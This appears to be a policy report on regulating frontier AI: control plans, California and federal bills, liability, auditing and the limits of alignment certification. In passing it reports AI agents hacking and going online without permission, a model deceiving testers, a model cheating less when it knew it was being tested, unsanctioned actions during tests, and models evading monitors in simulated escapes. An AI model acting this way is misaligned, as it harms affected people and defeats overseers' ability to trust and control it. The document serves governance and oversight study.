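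The plan's safety case relies on control, which means preventing a system from escaping or doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model's parameters out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and alert human monitors. A regulator could inspect most of these precautions directly, which is easier than establishing whether a model is aligned. Alexander accepts that these precautions would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan needs a ceiling.

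The plan also reduces the reward for being first. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, though they wouldn't release the parameters. A company that can't keep a discovery to itself has less reason to race for it, as Gan's model predicts. The summary also raises the concern that the plan gives companies too little reason to do safety research. A company that found a better alignment method would presumably have to share that too.

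Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the agreement collapses, as other arms control agreements have. By then, the two countries would have built far more data centres. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that a race to superintelligence would then be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. If a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion in AI abilities, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the plan could make things much worse.

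The AI Futures Project proposes putting China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival country could seize them. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own computers rather than let the other seize them. This requires both governments to carry out an expensive threat during a crisis. The group also expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which have the most power to lose.

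### Evaluators inside the company

California may act much sooner. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026, the first day of the state's new legislative session. The bill would rewrite SB 53. The table draws on her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) and *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text.

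| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that makes a model "frontier" | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| What makes a developer "large" | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in danger |
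| Models used only by staff | Regular summaries of the risks | Risk assessment before use begins |
| Outside checks | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | State-assigned evaluators oversee large developers |
| State's power over a dangerous model | Fines | Emergency orders to suspend training, use or release |

The change from revenue to research spending matters because a company can build a dangerous model before it has any customers. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Under SB 53, a company with no revenue would not have a large developer's duties, however much it spent. AB 1 would also extend incident reporting to cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. The catastrophic risks that developers must address would also include recursive self-improvement, in which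 AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

Evaluators inside a company mainly raise the chance that someone notices a violation. An evaluator at OpenAI in June 2026 might have asked why the hacking tests were running without a monitor. But even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would do little to deter a company that saves $100 million by skipping a safety measure. The emergency orders could matter more. Anthropic was earning about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that came from one model, suspending the model for a week would cost up to $650 million in sales. A 15% chance of suspension would then deter a company that could save $100 million by breaking the rules, if customers didn't switch to another of its models.

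Evaluators may come to sympathise with the people they work beside every day. A 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised, some of which had nearly collapsed the year before. To reduce this danger, the American nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors from one power plant to another after at most seven years. Under AB 1 the state would assign the evaluators, so a company couldn't pick a lenient one. The company might still offer them jobs later, and few people have the expertise for either role.

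Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about their pitfalls.

### A speed limit for AI research

Senator Josh Becker introduced a more aggressive bill on the same day. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how fast the largest developers can improve their models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe its two main limits in *Analyzing SB 27*:

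- A cap on research. A developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier AI research and development.
- A waiting period. For a set time after a developer last changed a frontier model, it could train, test and sell the model or use it for safety and security work, but not use it to automate the research that produces better models.

Both limits would begin on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could restrict the pace of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing power for safety. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power.

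These limits would reduce the reward for being first, because a month's head start is worth less if a developer can't use its new model to build the next one. The cap would also stop developers from responding to a safety quota by moving computing power from serving customers to improving capability, as they do in Gan's model.

A cap on the percentage of computing power that a company may use for research still allows that research to grow. A company might have to cut research from 50% of its computing power to 25%. If its total computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, then six months later its research would be using as much computing power as before the cut, though half as much as it would have used without the cap. A percentage cap also favours companies with many customers, because the computing power that serves them counts towards the total. Under a cap of 30%, a company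 with 100 units of computing power could use 30 for research, while a rival with 50 units and hardly any customers could use only 15.

Lifland and colleagues, who work with the AI Futures Project, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they think it has a serious loophole. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model just below the threshold can probably beat a larger one from several months earlier. A developer could therefore do its research with new, smaller models and lose little speed. The regulator could adjust the other limits, but legislators would have to remove or rewrite the exemption for smaller models.

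The group lists several other ways to get around the bill. A developer could choose the method of counting operations that makes its research look smallest, or let a startup do research with the developer's newest model and use the results. No independent party would have to verify the monthly reports until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap began.

The penalties could be much larger than SB 53's. The maximum is $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, per violation per day. If legislators set the percentage at 0.1%, a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, Anthropic's recent rate, could owe $68 million a day. Ignoring the cap for 90 days could cost it $6.1 billion. Lifland and colleagues still worry that the penalties might be too weak because they include no criminal charges.

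Companies would take a legal risk if they agreed to a speed limit among themselves. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are wary of the argument that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. Officials also have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because in 1969 the Justice Department accused America's largest carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced pollution. A state law that limits each developer separately avoids the problem, because no company has to make an agreement with a rival.

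Opponents will probably say that rules like these protect the leading companies from newcomers. Mowshowitz replies that the main restrictions in both bills apply only to frontier developers, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That is convincing for a startup below the thresholds, but less so for a company growing past them, which would face the restrictions before it had caught up with the leaders. Mowshowitz supports both bills but says he would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

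#### Can California move fast enough?

Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors both bills, the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1, and some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly welcomed them. But legislators will not start work in earnest until 4 January 2027, according to White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Newsom leaves office that month, so his successor will decide whether to sign the bills. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so starting SB 27 on 1 April 2027 would ordinarily require a two-thirds vote in each house.

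Even April could be too late. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers by May 2027. His colleagues expect it later in the year. Lifland and colleagues say SB 27 might provide an extra year or so, on a quite optimistic estimate.

Other proposals would halt some research. A package of bills introduced in California includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*). Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further with a federal bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). An effective ban would remove what companies stand to gain from building superintelligence, but it would also remove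 the benefits of a safe one, which would be a large loss if alignment really has been solved.

### The bills in Washington

Congress could override California's laws before or after the state strengthens them. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a federal bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts.

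Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

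Licensing evaluators lets the government remove one that approves everything. Without licensing, a company can choose a lenient evaluator, and careful ones may lose business. But a slow licensing office could leave too few evaluators.

The legal standard for blocking a model matters even more. GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people in OpenAI's tests, but it would have been hard to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, so under Anthropic's bill the government probably couldn't have stopped its release. The best argument for a demanding standard is that without one, a president could block a model to punish a company he disliked. A court could guard against that without requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe, by asking whether the company had produced a reasonable safety case. That would leave the burden of proof with the company, which knows the model best.

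Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. After the criticism, the company called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A House discussion draft, the bipartisan Great American AI Act, is more specific. Newsweek reports that, for three years after it passed, it would override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. As written, the draft could conflict with parts of California's new bills.

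A single national rule would give developers one set of duties to follow and prevent a state with few AI companies from gaining investment by being lax. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June commentary on another proposed federal framework, warns that Congress can override state laws quickly, while a federal regulator takes years to build. In between, there might be no working rules at all. One remedy would be to keep each state law in force until its federal replacement was running.

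The same commentary points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The framework would leave the government's AI testing centre to develop the measures with the companies it tests. Officials need those companies' knowledge, but the companies can use it to get tests they will pass. Anthropic's bill raises a similar concern, because the company was drafting a law that would restrain it. Legislators can reasonably borrow from a company's draft if they ask its rivals and critics what is missing. In this case, that scrutiny came about by accident when Politico published the draft.

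None of these proposals had become law by early December, and the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Senate Democrats were still debating how to regulate AI quickly, and one senator had proposed a select committee, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

### Making developers pay for the damage

A duty of care has more force if injured people can sue a company that neglects it. A House Democrat has released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, Law360 reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability makes developers bear more of the cost of the harm. Unlike a detailed safety rule, it doesn't go out of date when technology changes, because the company has to work out which precautions are worth their cost.

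The main limit of this approach is bankruptcy, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Compulsory insurance can help because the insurer charges for harm that the company couldn't pay for itself. For example, the developer worth $5 billion could spend $100 million on a measure that lowers the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. Without insurance, the measure would save it only $50 million in expected losses. If the law made it insure the other $45 billion, the measure would also cut its premiums by about $450 million, for a total saving of $500 million. Even $6 billion of compulsory cover would make the measure worthwhile.

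Compulsory insurance only works if insurers charge careful companies less. To do that, they have to know what precautions a developer takes and estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. Insurers are nervous about this, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. Compulsory cover could also drive out small developers, leaving fewer, richer companies in control of the technology. Legislators could limit this by requiring cover only for frontier models.

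In 1957, Congress passed a partial solution for America's nuclear industry, the Price-Anderson Act. The owner of each large reactor now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the other large reactors have to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, so each owner can lose money when another is careless. A similar pool would give OpenAI a financial interest in how well Anthropic monitored its agents. But Price-Anderson also caps what the industry pays, which leaves the public with any costs above the cap.

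No insurer can compensate anybody for human extinction, so Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making companies pay for such risks before they cause a catastrophe. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that courts should award extra damages when a small accident shows that the developer was also risking a catastrophe. Suppose an escaped AI agent does $10 million of damage, and the same negligence had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe was $1 billion, and a court could add about that much to the $10 million in damages.

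This would make near misses expensive, which SB 53 does not. However, a jury would have to guess the odds of a disaster that didn't occur. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual damages, so the punitive award for an accident that caused $10 million in damage would normally stay below $100 million. A statute that set the payments in advance might work better. Legislators would have to design it carefully, or companies would have even more reason to hide near misses.

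### Regulators for hire

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and the private regulators would have to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules, but could choose which one. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that missed the targets.

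Competition should encourage private regulators to find cheaper ways of achieving the same safety, which would lower the developer's cost of complying. It would also help rules keep up with technology, because they could change their methods without waiting for a legislature.

California has considered a milder version, SB 813. According to the California State Assembly, the bill would create independent verification organisations that could assess whether a model went beyond the legal minimum. AI safety groups support it and technology trade associations oppose it. By mid-September 2026, Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

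Private regulators might compete by being lenient instead. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and could go to another agency if they didn't like the rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that soon became almost worthless. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring the regulators' results. For a common problem such as agents deleting files, the government could compare the accident rates of each regulator's clients. But for a catastrophe that is likely to happen once in a century, a lenient regulator's record would look perfect until the catastrophe happened. The government would have to inspect the regulators' methods as well as their results, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

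### Changing the prize

Another approach is to reduce what a company gains by winning the AI race. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, for example those above 1% of the world's economic output. That threshold is now more than $1 trillion a year, so the promise costs a company almost nothing unless the company transforms the economy.

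Who gets the money matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chose a safety level of 0.4. Let the winner give a share *w* of its prize to the runner-up. The runner-up is then indifferent between overtaking and losing when

(*s* − Δ) × (1 − *w*) = *s* × (1 − *e* + *w*), which gives *s* = Δ × (1 − *w*) / (*e* − 2*w*).

If the winner gives a tenth to the runner-up (*w* = 0.1), the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the winner gives that tenth to the public instead, the leader's safety level rises only to 0.45. Both payments make winning less attractive, but paying the runner-up has a larger effect because it also makes losing less bad.

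Companies can achieve something similar by owning shares in each other. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it would gain something if Anthropic won. Part-owners compete less fiercely, which might make a race safer but is also why antitrust officials dislike such holdings. A company that had earned more than a trillion dollars from superintelligence might be powerful enough to break its promise under the windfall clause, so the government would need to collect the money early or make the payment a tax.

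A subsidy lowers a company's cost of safety. The company that bears a tenth of the harm values the $100 million measure at only $50 million, so it would adopt the measure if the government paid slightly more than half the cost. The rest of society would gain $450 million in expected safety for a little over $50 million. But companies could exaggerate their costs or take money for measures they would have paid for anyway. Guest and colleagues would therefore fund work that protects outsiders without improving the product. Subsidies may also encourage developers to go faster, as better alignment research does in Gan's model.

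Finally, a government could build the most advanced AI itself and be more careful than private companies. A public developer that joined the race would be one more rival unless it replaced the private developers or was so far ahead that it could wait without being overtaken. In race models, a lone developer takes more care, but these models leave out what its owner might do with the result. A government that controlled the only superintelligence could use it against its opponents and might never lose another election. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes an independent board, formal ways to dissent and stronger rights for whistleblowers. These would offer some protection, but they would restrain an ordinary government better than one determined to keep power.

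### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | What it changes for the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval with a safety case | Skipping safety work costs it the whole product | Nobody can yet measure the risk of a rare disaster |
| Embedded evaluators and emergency orders (AB 1) | Violations are easier to notice and cost more | Evaluators may grow too close to the company |
| Research cap and waiting period (SB 27) | Being first is worth less | Developers can switch to smaller models |
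| Liability and compulsory insurance | It bears more of the harm | The largest harms exceed what anyone can pay |
| Licensed private regulators | Compliance is cheaper | Regulators may compete by being lenient |
| Windfall sharing | Winning is worth less | The winner may be too powerful to make pay |
| Safety subsidies | The measure is cheaper | They may fund work that would have happened anyway |
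| A public developer | It has no private rivals if it replaces them | One government holds all the power |

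## Can outsiders check whether a company has complied?

Most of these mechanisms fail unless somebody outside the company can tell whether it has complied. An inspector might check whether the company followed a required procedure, such as running a monitor during every hacking test. This is much like ordinary auditing, because the inspector can see from the logs whether the monitor was running. An inspector might also check whether the model is aligned. That requires alignment science, because a model that has behaved well so far might still behave badly in a situation nobody has tested.

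Under California's SB 53, a company can follow its safety framework perfectly and still release a misaligned model. Milk inspectors mostly don't face this problem. They read a chart to see whether a dairy held its milk at 72°C for 15 seconds, and they needn't test every bottle, because microbiologists have established that this treatment kills the dangerous bacteria. Before anyone knew that, an inspector could have confirmed only that the dairy had followed its own procedure, and AI inspectors can still confirm only that much about a company.

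A proven alignment method would let AI inspectors work more like milk inspectors: they could check that the company had applied it to every model. Enforcement and alignment research therefore depend on each other. Without a proven method, a law that simply required models to be aligned would leave officials and company experts arguing over tests that neither side fully trusts.

### What METR could tell about Anthropic

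In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that, as of mid-July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to be good at acting in secret, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report covers a model that only Anthropic's staff used and that was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5.

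In October, METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason for reassurance will no longer hold as the models improve. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

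A favourable verdict is weak evidence if the reviewer would probably have given it even when the risk was high. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. A reviewer says it is low, and would say so 95% of the time if it were low and 60% of the time if it were high. The verdict should lower the reader's estimate only to about 14%. If the reviewer would call a high risk low only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 3%. Better alignment science would make outside reviews more informative by helping reviewers miss fewer high risks, even if they were no more honest or independent than before.

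Better access also helps outsiders check compliance. Anthropic's internal report contained examples that the company had withheld from the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critical review appear. But if a company can veto reviews, the public may never learn about the most critical ones.

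METR got much more access for its next assessment, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that this risk was very low.

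Greater access also meant that METR could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. A government inspector could ease this problem by showing the evidence to other officials in confidence, much as bank supervisors do.

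### Why nobody can certify a model completely

Even with full access, an inspector could not issue a perfect certificate of alignment. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers what happens if alignment means behaving properly on every possible input, and argues that no checking procedure can then have all of these properties:

- Soundness: it never passes a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never fails an aligned system.
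- Tractability: the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size, which is roughly what computer scientists mean by a practical method.

One obstacle is the computational difficulty of checking that a model has a given property on all inputs. For ordinary neural networks, this problem is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For an idealised model that can run any program, no method works in every case, however long it takes. Agarwal notes that today's language models aren't in that idealised class, because their memory and numerical precision are limited.

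The other obstacle is that any finite set of tests gives incomplete information about a system. Agarwal illustrates this with a toy system that takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 at least 95% of the time. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they behave differently only when *x* is between 0.04 and 0.06. An inspector who tests 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will get identical answers from both, and so can't reject the misaligned system without also rejecting the aligned one.

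With *n* tests, at least one gap is at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems is in the middle of that gap, a sound inspector wrongly rejects a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide. With nine tests, that range is at least 0.05 wide, and more tests narrow it but never eliminate it.

In the toy example, an inspector who knows that the boundary is at 0.05 can settle almost every case by testing that one point, and an inspector who can open the system and read θ needs no tests at all. A real model has no single number to read, and it can go wrong in many places. But the argument about gaps applies to inspectors who see only a model's answers, which is a good reason to let them look inside the model.

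Agarwal also shows that a checking procedure can have any two of the three properties:

| What the inspector gives up | What is still possible | Where it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | A verdict that is always right, but may take far too long | Small components, such as a controller with a limited job |
| Completeness | A quick guarantee for a limited range of inputs | Systems whose working conditions are predictable |
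| Soundness | A quick check of any system, which may pass a bad one | Large language models, including all current alignment tests |

Even a limited guarantee is hard to get. Agarwal trained a tiny network, with about 130 adjustable numbers, to keep its output above a limit throughout a square region. A verification tool that never wrongly passes a network could guarantee this for 49% of the region, but its results were inconclusive when the check covered 64% or more. Frontier models are vastly larger, and nobody can express "don't deceive people" as a limit on one number.

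Inspectors of frontier models will therefore depend on statistics for now. If a model passes *n* independent tests without failing, an inspector can be 95% confident that it fails less often than about 3 times in *n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Großmann pointed out that a heavily used system could still fail many times a day at that rate. But a regulator could compare the rate with a legal limit, which no regulator can do today.

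The statistics hold only if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't treat them differently. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot establish a model's underlying values if it adapts to being tested. In one experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 did adapt, cheating much less when its instructions called the exercise a benchmark. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) adds that ordinary tests cannot distinguish a model that will stay aligned after an update from one that won't. An inspector's approval should therefore lapse whenever the developer retrains the model, which frontier developers do often.

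Partial checks can still be useful. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state what the guarantee covers and what it doesn't. A regulator could require this of every safety case without waiting for better science.

### Evidence that is getting harder to read

METR's investigators could work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely because the agents had written down their reasoning. Future investigators may have less of this reasoning to work from. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated escapes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Taylor,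 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the team had expected.

This also makes procedural checks less valuable. A company could run its monitor during every test, satisfy every inspector and still catch less misconduct each year. Inspectors would have to check both that the monitor is on and that it works, perhaps by planting examples of misconduct and counting how many it finds. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way.

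A regulator could also require developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI capabilities must not advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. If readable reasoning makes a model slower or less capable, a rule that applies to every developer would keep careful ones from falling behind. But inspectors would need a reliable way to tell whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning it uses.

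### Who pays the auditor?

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to send its regulator a yearly audit, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half at random to spend two years under new rules:

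- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the usual price.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the standard in 29% of readings. The new rules reduced false reports by about 80%. The plants' pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

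Under the old system, auditors needed certificates, could lose them for false reports and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors usually charged less than the measurements cost to take, so some presumably didn't take them. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly on the plants that weren't paying them. A legislature should therefore focus more on who hires auditors than on finding honest ones.

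Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But they have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the bonuses began. The fall in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings that met the standard hardly changed.

Some of the reform would be fairly easy to apply to AI. A state can assign evaluators, as California's AB 1 proposes, and pay them from a fund that every frontier developer pays into. Random assignment would be less effective with only a handful of developers and evaluators, because the same people would keep meeting.

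Repeating the measurements is harder when the question is whether a model is aligned. A second engineer can sample the same pipe a week later, and a second auditor can check whether a monitor's logs are genuine, but no instrument measures alignment. A bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator might only reward both for having the same blind spots. The Gujarat reform is therefore a good guide to auditing procedures, but not to judging whether a model is aligned.

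Honest reports also need to be backed by a regulator that can impose serious penalties. When Gujarat's inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, the regulator responded over 70% of the time by threatening to close the plant or by cutting off its power. That probably explains why the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Under SB 53, an equally honest report about an AI company might lead only to a fine the company would hardly notice.

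Unlike Gujarat's auditors, METR's investigators took no payment for their work at OpenAI, but they needed the company's permission to be there. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and close ties to the industry, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

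The criticism about authority is the most serious. METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, so friendly ties haven't stopped it from criticizing the company. But Anthropic volunteered in September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and it can withdraw that offer. Only a legal duty to admit evaluators would let them speak bluntly without risking their access.

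### What an inspector would need

Inspectors would need frequent access to the models that a company uses only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from their internal agents, covering the month to 16 March. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed agents going online without permission. An inspector who came once a year could easily miss a change like that.

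Outsiders would also need the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests. It found three break-ins but missed some relevant transcripts. While assembling files for METR, it found those transcripts and, in them, a fourth break-in from January. So an outside check can help before the outsider has read anything, because the company has to put its records in order.

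Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other incidents as serious. Spending one minute on each flagged transcript would take a person about 77 years of full-time work. Inspectors will therefore have to use AI too, preferably a model from a different developer, since a misaligned model might overlook its own misconduct.

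Interviews can reveal things that logs don't record, such as why somebody left a monitor off. The employees who warned OpenAI's executives could have warned an inspector months before the break-in if they had been able to talk privately and without fear for their jobs. Interviews are also inexpensive, and an inspector doesn't need to understand neural networks to ask what staff are worried about.

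Each person with access to a frontier model gives thieves another possible way to steal it, so companies could provide secure rooms where inspectors can examine models and records but can't copy them. Inspectors also need to contain dangerous tests, which can reveal important faults but can also cause the kind of accident they are meant to detect. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of UK AISI's 43 test runs, and those actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. It reported the incident publicly in August.

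The scarcest resource is probably people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them. Public budgets for hiring them have been small by the industry's standards. Britain started the body that became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, less than Anthropic now takes in each day. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American equivalent in 2024, an amount Anthropic now earns in less than 90 minutes. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them did other work, such as promoting the use of AI.

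AI developers could pay for more inspectors without choosing them. America's nuclear regulator already recovers most of its budget from the companies it oversees. A levy of 0.1% on revenue would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic alone, at its recent revenue rate. That could pay for several hundred inspectors, if governments could find enough skilled people and compete with Anthropic to hire them.

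## Must the rules reach every developer in the world?

Laws in America and Europe apply to companies that do business there, but several of the world's leading developers are Chinese. Hiring more inspectors wouldn't let California demand to see DeepSeek's logs in Hangzhou. How much this matters depends on whether careful developers can protect everyone from careless ones.

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished two kinds of shared protection, and AI safety could be either kind. On an island where each family builds the sea wall along its own land, water comes in over the lowest stretch, so one family that neglects its section can flood everyone. When several batteries fire at an incoming missile, one hit saves the city even if every other shot misses.

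### If one careless developer is enough

Suppose ten developers could each cause a disaster, and each has a 95% chance of complying with the rules. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten comply is about 60% (0.95^10). With twenty developers, it falls to about 36%. For a 95% chance that all ten comply, each would need about a 99.5% chance of complying. Companies that face the same inspectors and read about the same scandals will probably comply or lapse together, which raises the chance that all ten comply, though never above 95%.

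A rule can be useful without covering every developer. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it skips the precautions and no chance if it takes them. Without a rule, each developer takes the precautions half the time, so each has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. A rule that makes some developers always take the precautions removes that risk for them, even if the others don't change.

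| Developers under the rule | Chance that all ten take the precautions | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 40% |
| Nine | 32% | 9% |
| Ten | 60% | 5% |

A rule that covers nine of ten developers removes most of the danger, even though the tenth could still cause a disaster alone. The table leaves out how the rule might affect the tenth developer, which might gain customers and take the lead. Gan's model includes such effects, and in it one lab's restraint still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

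### If the leaders can protect everyone else

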